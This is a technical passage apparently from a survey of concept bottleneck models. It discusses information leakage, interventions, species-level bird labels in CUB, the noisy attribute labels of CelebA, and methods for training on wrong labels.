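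On CelebA, "big lips" and "bald" seemed to contribute most. Only about 2 percent of faces are labelled "bald", so that label does little to help predict whether a face is labelled male. But a graded score that is higher for short hair than for long hair would help a lot. The experiment does not show whether the CBM had encoded unrelated information in its concepts or had learned a graded version of baldness.

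Debole and colleagues also trained a CBM on concept labels from LLaVA-Phi3, a model that answers questions about images. The CBM's leakage on CelebA was 0.99. This score was still calculated with CelebA's own labels, so any difference between the two sets of labels could affect it, even where LLaVA-Phi3 was right and CelebA was wrong.

### Correcting one of two overlapping concepts

If a model predicts two concepts from the same proxy, a mistake about the proxy makes both predictions wrong. A person who corrects only one then leaves a standard CBM with an unlikely combination. Suppose a model uses lipstick to predict both "wearing lipstick" and "heavy makeup", and misses the lipstick in a dark photograph. If someone changes "wearing lipstick" to "yes", "heavy makeup" stays at "no", although most faces with lipstick also have heavy makeup.

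The effect on the class depends on how the class predictor divides its weight between the two concepts. Imagine two models that predict whether a photograph comes from a formal event, with a positive score meaning "yes":

score A = 4 × (lipstick) − 2

score B = 2 × (lipstick) + 2 × (heavy makeup) − 2

The scores are identical on the roughly 90 percent of faces where the two concepts agree, so the training data give little reason to prefer either model. In the dark photograph, both scores start at −2. Correcting lipstick raises score A to 2 but score B only to 0. Correcting heavy makeup instead leaves score A at −2 and raises score B to 0. Two models with almost the same accuracy can therefore respond differently to the same correction.

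*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes much of the effort that interventions require to this separate treatment of concepts. Its method uses statistical relationships between concepts to adjust the others after each correction, which raises concept and task accuracy without changing the underlying model. As with stochastic CBMs, whether the adjusted values also describe the image better depends on why the labels overlap.

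Correcting a concept can also lower task accuracy when the concept's number contains extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two CBMs on simple drawings with independent concepts, one that passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 and one that passed on raw scores of any size. The two models had similar accuracies, but replacing randomly chosen concepts with the correct values raised task accuracy for the first and lowered it for the second. The second model was also more impure on both impurity measures.

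Parisini and colleagues report a more extreme case. Two CBMs trained on pictures of coloured shapes both had 100 percent concept and task accuracy. When they replaced every concept prediction with the true label, one model's task accuracy stayed the same and the other's fell to about 33 percent. Every prediction already rounded to the true label, so the replacements only removed the extra information that the second model depended on.

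Parisini and colleagues compared each score with the accuracy lost in this kind of test across many models. On CUB, the correlation was 0.72 for concepts-task leakage, 0.67 for interconcept leakage and 0.44 for oracle impurity. They also used three artificial datasets where they could control how strongly the concepts depended on one another. Stronger dependence lowered the correlation for every score on every dataset, so the scores were less reliable indicators of failed interventions when concepts overlapped. For concepts-task leakage, the correlation fell from a range of 0.75–0.84 to 0.54–0.79.

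A good response to corrections is weaker evidence when the model is a CEM, because CEMs are trained with corrections. On CUB, Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors selected by correct values contained more information about the class than the other vectors did, so a correction can improve the prediction by supplying information about the species as well as the named concept.

Erogullari and colleagues tried to separate overlapping concepts in already trained networks. Their method adjusts the concept directions to be closer to right angles to each other, while keeping each pointed towards its own concept. In tests with CelebA and images of artificial birds, this let them add one concept to an image, or suppress it inside the network, with less effect on correlated concepts.

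### Purity and leakage in CBM-Bench

Alshami and colleagues measured purity and leakage on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, but not on CelebA. They compared three hard CBMs with three soft models, which pass on graded values or vectors. The hard models had higher purity on all three datasets and almost no leakage. The soft models leaked more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where every type of model also had lower purity.

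The formulas explain part of this pattern. A yes-or-no value contains at most 1 bit of information. CUB has 200 roughly equally common species, so the uncertainty about the class is about 7.6 bits and a hard concept's leakage cannot exceed 0.13. The actual limit is even lower on CUB, because every image of a species has the same concept labels, and those labels already reveal as much about the species as yes-or-no values can.

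Rare labels partly explain the low purity on PartImageNet. Two rare labels are both "no" on nearly every image, so the purity formula counts them as similar even if they never occur together. The labels "aeroplane body" and "aeroplane head" appear in 259 and 250 of the 20,457 training images. Perfect detection of the aeroplane's body could score at most 0.16, and less if the two parts usually appear together. Applying the same limit to all 40 parts gives a maximum average of about 0.29 for a perfect model, using base-2 logarithms. Purity therefore can't be compared across datasets without calculating what the true labels would score.

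Task accuracy gives clearer evidence of leakage on PartImageNet. A classifier given the true yes-or-no concepts identified the class only about 12 percent of the time, and the hard CBMs reached 9 to 10 percent. The soft models reached 71 to 75 percent, close to the 77 percent of an ordinary network. Most of their accuracy must have come from information missing from the concept labels.

Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy probably limited leakage in the soft models. But a model that always answered "absent" would be 92 percent accurate on this dataset, and a predicted value can round to the correct label while encoding much other information. Their experiments support a weaker version of the claim. Giving concept errors more weight in training reduced leakage on PartImageNet but made little difference for the soft models on CUB.

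They also define an "intervention risk" as the sum of three scores: leakage, the share of attribution outside the correct region, and 1 minus purity. They describe it as a heuristic and report its parts separately. On PartImageNet, the purity limit of 0.29 means that the purity term would add at least 0.71 to the risk of a model that detected every concept perfectly.

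## Bird labels assigned by species

The classes in CUB are real bird species, so researchers don't have to invent classes as they do for CelebA. But most work on concept models uses a processed version of CUB's concept labels, in which every photograph of a species has the same labels. A model can therefore predict a bird's concepts from its species, even when the relevant part of the bird is out of view. An audit published in October 2026 examined how much of the accuracy reported on CUB comes from predicting concepts this way.

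### From 312 answers per image to 112 labels per species

Koh and colleagues took their majority vote within each species because they considered the original answers noisy. Each image had only one annotator, who was not a bird expert, and many of the options are similar. Some annotators might call a belly red, for example, while others call the same species' belly rufous, a reddish brown. After the vote, Koh and colleagues dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 of the 200 species had, leaving 112 of the 312. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains that attributes found in so few species offer too few positive examples to learn from.

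The vote assumes that all birds of a species look alike. Koh and colleagues considered this mostly true, but listed hidden body parts and differences between sexes and ages as exceptions. For instance, male red-winged blackbirds are black and females are streaky brown, so if most of the photographs show males, the vote labels the females black as well. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure* warns that the vote can make a model less fair, although it improves overall performance.

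A majority vote can also remove an attribute that most annotators saw but labelled differently. Suppose a species has 60 photographs, and annotators mark the belly as red in 27 and as rufous in 24. Neither colour reaches a majority, so the processed labels include neither for that species.

These labels are still the standard. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (October 2026) uses the same 112 class-level concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) gave the completeness of the resulting concept set as another reason for using one list per species.

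### Predicting concepts from the species

After the vote, a bird's concept labels depend only on its species. A model that recognises a crow can therefore output the crow's 112 labels from the species alone. If it identified every bird's species correctly, its concept accuracy would be 100 percent.

Even a model that makes mistakes would do well. The ordinary network that Koh and colleagues trained without concepts misidentified 17.5 percent of the birds. Suppose someone gave it a table with the list of concepts for each species. For a misidentified bird, it would return the wrong list, but species that a network confuses probably look alike and share most of their labels. If the two lists differed on 20 of the 112 labels on average, the concept error would be

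0.175 × 20 / 112 = 3.1%

which is the lowest concept error that Koh and colleagues reported for any CBM.

The 112 concepts are therefore not separate tests. "Black wing" and "black tail" describe different parts of the bird. If the labels recorded what was visible in each image, a photograph with the tail hidden would show whether a model could tell the two apart. With class-level labels, only a species with one and not the other allows this test. The test set has 5,794 images and about 649,000 concept labels, but these labels repeat 22,400 facts about species (200 species × 112 concepts), all of which also appear in the training data.

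Training on these labels encourages a model to predict attributes from the wrong parts of an image. CUB records whether each part is visible, but Koh and colleagues did not use this information in training. If a species has a striped tail, the model must predict "striped tail" even for a photograph that cuts the tail off, which it can do only from other evidence.

Having few combinations of concept values may make this worse. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* varied how many of the available combinations a model saw in training. With more combinations, the model's score for a concept varied less between images that shared a label for it. CUB has at most 200 combinations after the vote, one per species.

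### How often the two sets of labels conflict

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew et al., October 2026) compares the class-level labels with the original answers for the same 112 concepts. The two agree on about 82 percent of image-concept pairs. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because most concepts are absent from most birds, and the audit does not correct for it.

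Saralajew and colleagues identify three causes of the conflicts: some parts are not visible in a photograph, the vote overrules minorities within a species, and annotators make mistakes. For example, one annotator described the body and tail of a bird whose photograph showed only its head.

Hidden parts are probably not the main cause of these conflicts. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the answers that annotators had marked "definitely", about 55 percent of the pairs, agreement rose only to about 84 percent. These figures imply that roughly half of all conflicts involve an answer the annotator was sure of. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the annotator saw a concept that is labeled absent for the class. A vote split between red and rufous produces this kind of conflict, whereas a hidden part would usually lead the annotator to miss a concept that is labeled present.

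According to Saralajew and colleagues, a model that followed the evidence in each image would match only about 82 percent of the class-level labels, so a much higher score requires clues to the species. This estimate assumes that the annotators' answers are correct. If an annotator missed a visible wing bar and the vote restored it, a model that detected the wing bar would match the class-level label but not the annotator's. A model using only visible evidence could therefore score somewhat above 82 percent, though it could not detect the colour of a leg outside the frame.

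The audit also trained models on one set of labels and tested them on the other. The local model in the table predicts each concept from a small part of the image.

| Concept accuracy | CBM | CEM | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on class-level labels | 94.6% | 94.9% | 90.4% |
| Trained on class-level, tested on instance-level | 81.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Trained on instance-level, tested on class-level | 84.1% | 84.1% | 77.7% |
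| Trained and tested on instance-level labels | 80.0% | 79.8% | 74.8% |

All three models matched the individual annotators better when trained on the class-level labels than on the annotators' own answers. The vote removed noise, as Koh and colleagues intended.

Saralajew and colleagues conclude from the middle two rows that both sets of labels describe the same attributes. But accuracies near 80 percent are weak evidence for this, because a model can get many labels right by always predicting "absent". Doing so does not raise AUC, which was only 64 percent for the CBM and 67 percent for the CEM when both training and testing used instance-level labels. With class-level labels, AUC was about 90 percent for both models.

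### Naming the species from the annotators' answers

The next part of the audit tested how well the concept labels identify the species without the image. Saralajew and colleagues gave three kinds of classifier the instance-level labels of each photograph. The best, a small neural network, named the correct species 37.5 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 0.5 percent of the time, and widely used CBMs and CEMs are right more than 70 percent of the time. Discarding every answer that the annotator was not sure of made the result worse, because it removed more information than noise.

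They did not run this test on the class-level labels because each species has its own unique list, so a classifier would only have to memorise 200 lists. This also explains why Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose CUB in 2022 as their example of a complete concept set, while Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete. The class-level labels are complete because they always identify the species, but the concepts an annotator recorded for a single photograph usually aren't enough to identify it.

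Saralajew and colleagues treat 37 percent as the centre of a reference band rather than a ceiling. Annotators' mistakes lower the figure, and a model can use details that yes-or-no answers leave out, such as the exact shade of a wing. A model with 70 percent task accuracy may therefore still be using the named concepts. The gap of more than 30 points shows only that the annotators' answers can't account for the model's accuracy, so the gap needs another explanation.

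### Information outside the concept scores

A model's class prediction may use information that its concept scores do not contain. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a CBM and a CEM, then fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the concept scores alone. If the model does better than the probe, it may be using information outside the scores. They repeated the test with the scores rounded to yes or no and, for the CEM, with the full concept vectors. Each figure in the table is an average over three training runs.

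| Model and training labels | Model's own task accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The CEM did 7 points better than the probe on its concept scores with class-level labels, and 15 points better with instance-level labels. The probe on its vectors recovered most or all of the difference, so the vectors contained the information missing from the scores, and the probe was strong enough to use it. The CEM's concept scores therefore don't show everything that its prediction depends on. The CBM's gaps were smaller, and Saralajew and colleagues note that they may arise partly because the class predictor was trained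 together with the rest of the model, while the probe was fitted afterwards.

Rounding the concept scores, which researchers often do to prevent leakage, made almost no difference to the models trained on class-level labels. The resulting 112 yes-or-no answers were enough to name the species about 69 percent of the time, because the labels themselves encode the species. The leakage formulas in the previous section exclude this information, since they subtract whatever the labels already reveal.

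The CEM's rounded predictions for an image differed from the closest of the 200 species lists on only about 4 of the 112 concepts on average. That closest list belonged to the correct species for 70.5 percent of the images.

### Restricting a model to small patches

Concept scores can also contain information about the species from the wrong part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues examined four design features that might allow this: how much of the image the model uses for each concept, whether all concepts share one internal representation, whether the size of that representation affects the scores, and whether the concept predictor is also trained on the class error.

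For the first, they replaced ResNet50, an ordinary network, with versions of BagNet, which computes each feature from a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. For every concept, the model compares each patch with a learned vector for that concept and keeps the highest similarity as the concept score. All four models in the table had a separate representation for each concept and learned only from the class-level concept labels. A probe then predicted the species from the scores.

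| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the information about species in the ResNet50 scores came from outside a local patch. The smaller patches are harder to interpret because they don't cover enough of the bird to show a shape or a pattern, so the model also gets worse at detecting the concepts.

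Training the 33-pixel model on species as well as concepts made its concept scores more useful for identifying species but less accurate as descriptions of the birds. The probe's accuracy rose from 43 to 55 percent, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4 to 70.6 percent. Using one shared representation for all the concepts lowered both measures, and the 33-pixel model's probe accuracy fell to 21 percent. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to their scoring method, which makes it hard for one shared vector to match several concepts at once.

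The size of the representation got its own test on a standard CBM. That model's score for a concept is

score = (length of image vector) × (length of concept vector) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Only the angle shows how well the image matches the concept, yet the two lengths explained 99.7 percent of the variation in scores. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, task accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 percent, although concept accuracy barely changed. A long image vector tended to push many concept scores to their extremes at once, and the class predictor evidently relied on this.

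These experiments do not show exactly how much of the accuracy comes from each of the four causes. Saralajew and colleagues did not test every combination of settings (there is no ResNet50 version trained on both concepts and species, for example), and replacing ResNet50 with BagNet may change more than the patch size. They describe 43 percent as close to the reference band around 37 percent, and they also count the 25 percent that the same model reached with instance-level labels as within the band. A band that includes both figures is too wide to show that the model uses only the information in the named concepts.

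### The head as evidence for the tail

The local model takes each score from a single patch, so one can see which part of the bird it used. CUB also includes the positions of 15 body parts, which were not used to train the model. Saralajew and colleagues counted a concept as correctly located if the centre of the highest-scoring patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part. They included only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, and only when the part was visible and the annotator was at least fairly certain.

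| Part named by the concept | Correctly located, class-level training | Correctly located, instance-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level training, the model predicted most body, wing and tail concepts from other parts of the image, usually the head. The head is the best indicator of the species, and the species determines every label, so the model can use the head to predict labels for the rest of the bird. Limiting the model to a small patch for each concept does not ensure that it uses the right patch.

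With instance-level training, the model located head concepts correctly less often but concepts for all other parts more often, although legs barely improved. The overall improvement was modest on a stricter test, which took pairs of concepts that share a description, such as a black wing and a black tail, and checked whether the patch for one was closer to its own part than to the other's. The model passed 51.9 percent of the time with class-level training and 56.9 percent with instance-level training, where chance is 50 percent.

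Earlier studies had found similar behaviour in ordinary CBMs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) mapped the pixels that most affected a concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers cautioned that such maps may be unsuited to concept models. The BagNet test avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to estimate where a score came from.

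### Hiding the relevant part

Another way to test a concept score is to hide the part it describes. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) show an image of one bird for which a CBM predicted a gray forehead with 86.4 percent probability. After they removed the bird's head from the image, the probability was still 82.7 percent.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* tested on CUB whether hiding the part of the bird that a concept describes changes the concept prediction more than hiding an unrelated part. In a CBM, hiding the described part changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In a CEM, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. With the tail blacked out, a model could still predict the tail's colour, apparently from the head or body.

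Saralajew and colleagues instead blurred parts of the bird and compared the effect with blurring a random area. Blurring the relevant part lowered the CEM's concept scores by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than blurring a random area, yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases. A person reading the concept scores would have had little indication of why the prediction changed.

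The local model's scores fell by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than for a random area. Its scores run from −1 to 1, while the CEM's are probabilities, which can stay close to 1 even when the evidence for them weakens. The two models also used different networks and different crops of the photographs. These differences mean that the results don't show the local model to be 13 times as sensitive as the CEM, so Saralajew and colleagues compare each model only with its own controls.

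Blurring also confirmed that the local model depended on the head. The model's scores fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred, but by only 0.135 when other parts were.

### Correcting concepts with species labels

Simulated interventions on CUB usually use the class-level labels. Koh and colleagues called their results optimistic because using these labels assumes that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concepts. Each correction also gives the class predictor one of the species' labels, so after all 112 values are set, it has the species' complete set, whatever the photograph shows.

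Hidden parts cause a further problem. Koh and colleagues say in their main text that they corrected a concept only if it was visible, but in their appendix that they set invisible concepts to "absent". Under the second rule, a bird's striped tail is marked absent when the tail is out of view, although the model learned from labels that gave every bird of that species a striped tail.

Human participants need concepts they can check against the image. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports a user study with six concepts that distinguish Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The researchers left out concepts that seemed subjective, such as the bird's main colour. They also kept only photographs in which all the relevant parts were clearly visible, because the class-level labels would otherwise have included concepts that participants could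 not verify.

Annotators may also be unsure of what they see. CUB's annotators could mark an answer as a guess, but the majority vote discards these marks. The marks are also limited. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that each one covers a whole group of options, so if someone guesses that a wing is brown, the mark does not show whether they thought it might be grey or black.

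The audit did not test interventions, but it argues that they can go wrong if a score for the tail depends on the head, because the class predictor has then learned to use the score as evidence about the head. A person who corrects the score by looking at the tail is therefore not correcting the information about the head that the model used.

### When extra information may be harmless

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model with an incomplete concept set needs some leakage, or information beyond the named concepts, to be accurate. It calls leakage benign if the model retains the information about the class that the concepts leave out and keeps each concept's own information in the part that an intervention replaces.

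He tested this on a version of CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A CBM that learned its class predictor from the concept labels alone reached 47.6 percent task accuracy. A hybrid CBM, with 500 extra numbers that have no concept labels, reached 73.3 percent and also did better under interventions. The hybrid's training penalized wrong class predictions made after all the concepts had been corrected.

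The hybrid model also seemed to use the concepts much as the first model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted inputs in the two models' class predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two training runs of the first model. Without the penalty, only two of the five matched.

Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but say one must first find out where the extra information comes from. The 22-concept experiment does not establish this for CUB. Its two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.7 and 93.9 percent, but a model that inferred every concept from the head could do just as well on class-level labels. Even if the hybrid model keeps its extra information separate from its score for the tail, it may still base that score on the head.

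### The opposite fault from CelebA's

CelebA's labels describe individual photographs, but the dataset has no natural class, so researchers compute one from the labels. A model that predicts the right attributes has therefore also found the class. In CUB, the natural class is the species, and researchers assign concept labels to each species by voting, so a model that recognises the species has also found the concepts. In both datasets, one of the two scores that papers report depends partly on the other.

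The species still provides an outside check on the model, but after the vote, high task accuracy is weak evidence that the concept labels are correct. If someone replaced the list for each species with 112 random answers, a model that could recognise the species could still learn the lists, and its class predictor could use them to name the birds. Concept accuracy and task accuracy could both be high even though the "black wing" label no longer had anything to do with wings.

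The original answers for CUB still exist, so researchers can train and test on them despite the noise. AwA2 has only ever had one list of attributes for each kind of animal, so repeating the audit's comparison there would require labeling the photographs first.

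## The effect of wrong labels and attempts to repair them

Researchers train a model on some concept labels and test it on others, so wrong labels can do harm at both stages. How much harm they do depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

### Scoring against wrong labels

Suppose a model gives the true answer for a share a of the images, and a share e of the yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

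measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95 percent scores 86 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 90 percent scores 82 percent. The gap shrinks from five points to four, but the better model still ranks first. A perfect model scores 1 − e, where e is the share of wrong labels, so the highest score here is 90 percent, except by luck.

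Published results for "mouth slightly open" exceed this limit. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, 20.9 percent of CelebA's "false" labels for this attribute were wrong, and 1.6 percent of the "true" ones. "False" makes up 51.7 percent of the labels, so a person who read every mouth as the auditors did would match

1 − (0.517 × 0.209 + 0.483 × 0.016) = 88%

of the original labels. Wu and colleagues do not make this calculation, but they trained four networks on the original labels, and all four scored about 94 percent. If the errors were random, the first formula would give these networks a true accuracy of 107 percent. So the errors can't be random, and the networks must have learned to reproduce many of them.

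Even 88 percent is probably too high. When Wu and colleagues relabelled the attribute throughout CelebA using a written definition, the number of "true" labels rose from 97,942 to 127,932. At least 29,990 labels, about 15 percent, therefore changed, so someone who applied the new definition perfectly would match at most 85 percent of the old labels. The next table shows how the four networks performed with each set of labels.

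| Training labels | Accuracy on original test labels | Accuracy on cleaned test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0–94.2% | 85.2–86.0% |
| Cleaned | 85.3–86.1% | 95.2–95.5% |

The ranking reverses on the original test labels, where the networks trained on original labels lead by about eight points, although they are nine or ten points worse at judging mouths. They score higher because they learned the labelling company's habits. De Felice and colleagues used the same attribute as a class, and their causal model beat a stochastic CBM by 2.5 points. Because about 15 percent of the labels are in dispute, that lead doesn't show which model judges mouths better.

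### Training on randomly changed labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured what wrong labels do in training by adding errors themselves. They took the concept labels of CUB and AwA2 and flipped each yes-or-no value with a fixed probability, separately for every image. Then they trained the concept predictor and the class predictor independently. These are the results on CUB:

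| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Task accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Flipping one label in ten lowered concept accuracy by only 2.7 points, or three more wrong values per bird, but lowered task accuracy by 16.6 points. The new mistakes fell mainly on the concepts that most influence the class prediction. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible for a given species if it lost more accuracy than average, which was true of about 23 percent of concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all susceptible.

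With 40 percent of the labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6 percent on the susceptible concepts and 98.6 percent on the others. Guessing would have given about 50 percent. The model may have begun predicting "absent" for almost every concept, which is right for most concepts but wrong for the ones a species has.

The last column of the table shows which predictor caused the drop in accuracy. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the class predictor still classified 89.4 percent of the birds correctly when given correct concepts, so most of the drop came from the concept predictor. With 40 percent flipped, even correcting all 112 concepts left the model less accurate than one trained on unflipped labels and given no corrections.

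Task accuracy fell less on AwA2, from 86.5 to 77.1 percent when 30 percent of the labels were flipped. This may be partly because AwA2 has hundreds of images per animal, while CUB has about 30 training images per species. All images of a class have the same labels before the flips, so a model can average out the errors. With 40 percent flipped, the majority of 30 labels is wrong about 14 percent of the time, but the majority of several hundred is almost never wrong.

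Joint training hid much of the damage from wrong labels. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, a jointly trained CBM still had a task accuracy of 50.1 percent on CUB and 81.7 percent on AwA2, but its concept accuracy was about 57 percent on both, little better than chance. Most of the information about the class must therefore have passed through the concept layer as leakage.

Park and colleagues also tried labels whose errors were the same for every image of a species. They asked ChatGPT which of the 112 concepts each CUB species has and trained a CBM on the answers. The answers agreed with the usual labels only 21.8 percent of the time, but task accuracy was 68.5 percent, just 5.8 points below normal. (If 21.8 percent were the plain share of matching yes-or-no values, the opposite answers would match 78 percent, so the figure probably measures something else, such as overlap among the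 concepts marked present.)

Randomly flipping a tenth of the labels lowered task accuracy almost three times as much, so task accuracy can reveal inconsistent labels but is a poor test for consistently wrong ones. The errors in "mouth slightly open" suggest that many of CelebA's wrong labels are consistent.

### Training methods that tolerate errors

As a remedy, Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization. At each training step, this method shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that increases the error most. It then calculates the update that would reduce the error from there and applies it to the original weights. This makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, and earlier work had found that wrong labels harm such models less.

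On CUB, the method raised task accuracy by 4.7 points when no labels were flipped, 3.9 when 20 percent were flipped and 1.0 when 40 percent were flipped. Since it helped most when no labels were flipped, it looks more like a general improvement than a repair for noisy labels.

With 20 percent of the training labels flipped, correcting ten random concepts raised task accuracy from 50.3 to 62.1 percent, while correcting the ten most uncertain ones raised it to 82.0 percent. But making these corrections requires someone who knows the right values, which in the experiment came from the dataset.

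*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises, by adapting a method for training language models on human preferences. The usual loss treats every label as correct, but the new one assumes only that the recorded label is better than a value drawn at random from the model's own prediction. If the two values are the same, the model does not change.

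Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The average strength of the pull towards that label is then proportional to

1 − p with the usual loss

(1 − p)² with the preference loss

The paper proves that wrong labels distort training updates less under the preference loss. However, this loss squares the size of each update, which also shrinks the updates from correct labels. If a model gives the true value a probability of 0.9, a wrong label produces an update 9 times as large as a correct one with the usual loss (0.9 against 0.1) and 81 times as large with the preference loss (0.81 against 0.01). The proof therefore doesn't show that the method will learn better concepts, and that claim depends on experiments.

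One experiment flipped CUB's training labels at rates that depended on the annotator's certainty, from 10 percent of the "definitely" answers to 40 percent of the least certain. With these flips, a CBM trained with the preference loss reached 79.3 percent task accuracy and 91.3 percent concept AUC, compared with 73.3 and 87.6 percent for the usual loss. Without any flips, task accuracy was 80.0 percent with the preference loss and 75.3 percent with the usual loss, so most of the six-point lead was not due to the added errors.

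When no errors were added to CelebA's labels, the preference loss raised a CBM's task accuracy from 28.3 to 31.0 percent but lowered its concept AUC from 87.3 to 85.7 percent. If CelebA's labels are the standard, the method made the concept predictions slightly worse.

### Cleaning one attribute

New training methods leave the wrong labels in the test set. To correct the labels themselves, Wu and colleagues first labelled CelebA's test images for "mouth slightly open" by hand and trained several classifiers on random subsets of them. They then applied the classifiers to the remaining images and grouped those images by how many classifiers agreed.

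They accepted the labels of a group with high agreement if a hand check found an error rate below the target of 5 percent. They labelled small groups with low agreement by hand and put the rest through another round. In total, they labelled 60,858 images by hand, or 30 percent of the dataset.

They also dropped 166 images as unusable, mostly because no face was visible, and gave 797 others the value "information not visible". A concept model can ignore this third value. Yan and colleagues, for instance, treat a concept as unobserved if cropping has removed the relevant part of the image, and leave it out of both the training loss and the concept scores.

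Wu and colleagues' best network scored 94.2 percent before label cleaning and 95.5 percent after, but the two scores use different test labels. The cleaned test set is also not fully separate from training, because classifiers trained on the test images helped label the training images. Maps of the image areas that most affected the prediction are better evidence. Averaged over the test set, the maps centred on the mouth for a network trained on the cleaned labels but showed no clear focus there for one trained on the original labels.

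Accuracy falls from about 94 to 85 percent when only the test labels are cleaned, so Wu and colleagues call such cleaning counterproductive. However, the lower figure is the useful one for judging whether a network can tell an open mouth from a closed one, because it is measured against the cleaned labels.

This work repaired one attribute. Cleaning all 40 at the same rate would take about 2.4 million manual judgements. It would also require a definition of each attribute that people can apply consistently, and nobody has written one for "high cheekbones" or "oval face".

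### Dropping subjective attributes

Leaving out the doubtful attributes takes much less work than correcting their labels. In *CoLiDR*, which presents a new concept model, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) keep 20 of CelebA's 40 attributes, which they consider objective and easy to check on a map of the image. Their choice doesn't match the results of Wu and colleagues' two annotators. Ten of the 20, including high cheekbones and narrow eyes, are attributes on which the annotators agreed at most 85 percent of the time. Six of the 12 most consistent attributes, including eyeglasses, are missing.

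Sinha and colleagues also cut AwA2's attributes from 85 to 30. They dropped "eats fish" as subjective, although it is a fact about an animal. Dropping it makes sense only because a photograph rarely shows it. Their cut therefore combines two reasons for distrusting a label, that it is subjective and that it is rarely visible in the image.

Dropping attributes can also change the task. On CelebA, Sinha and colleagues predict which of ten clusters an image belongs to, while an earlier paper used four. Sinha and colleagues changed the number because they used different concepts, so we can't tell whether their selection helped by comparing the two papers' accuracies. Yan and colleagues removed "attractive" only from the concepts, so it is still part of the class. A shorter list of concepts is also more likely to be incomplete, which encourages leakage.

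### Recording uncertainty

A label can also reflect disagreement between annotators. If seven of ten annotators call a nose pointy, the label could be 0.7 instead of 1. With the usual loss, the best prediction for that image is then also 0.7, so training no longer pushes the model to be more certain than the annotators were. CelebA has one value per attribute and image, and collecting ten for each would require about 81 million answers.

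CUB already has certainty marks, but Collins and colleagues pointed out that each mark covers a whole group of options. The CUB audit also found that answers marked "definitely" match the class-level labels little better than average. The preference-loss experiment used the marks only to decide where to add errors, so it doesn't show whether training on the annotators' doubts would help.

Recording doubt works best for borderline cases of a clear concept, such as thinning hair for "bald", but it does not make a subjective label such as "attractive" more objective.

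### Relabelling with vision-language models

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can label images far more cheaply than people can. Lu and Zhong estimated that labelling all 40 attributes for 1,000 CelebA images costs about $4 with LLaVA-NeXT and between $530 and $2,420 with human labellers at published prices. The model's answers matched 79.5 percent of the original labels.

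Two reviewers then relabelled only the cases where the model and CelebA disagreed. With their answer as the deciding vote, the model agreed with the majority on 89.1 percent of all labels, and Lu and Zhong conclude that such models could replace some human annotators. But by their published counts, CelebA's original labels agree with the same majority on 90.4 percent, so replacing every label with the model's would have made the dataset slightly worse. Both figures are probably too high, because the reviewers never saw cases where the model and CelebA had made the same mistake.

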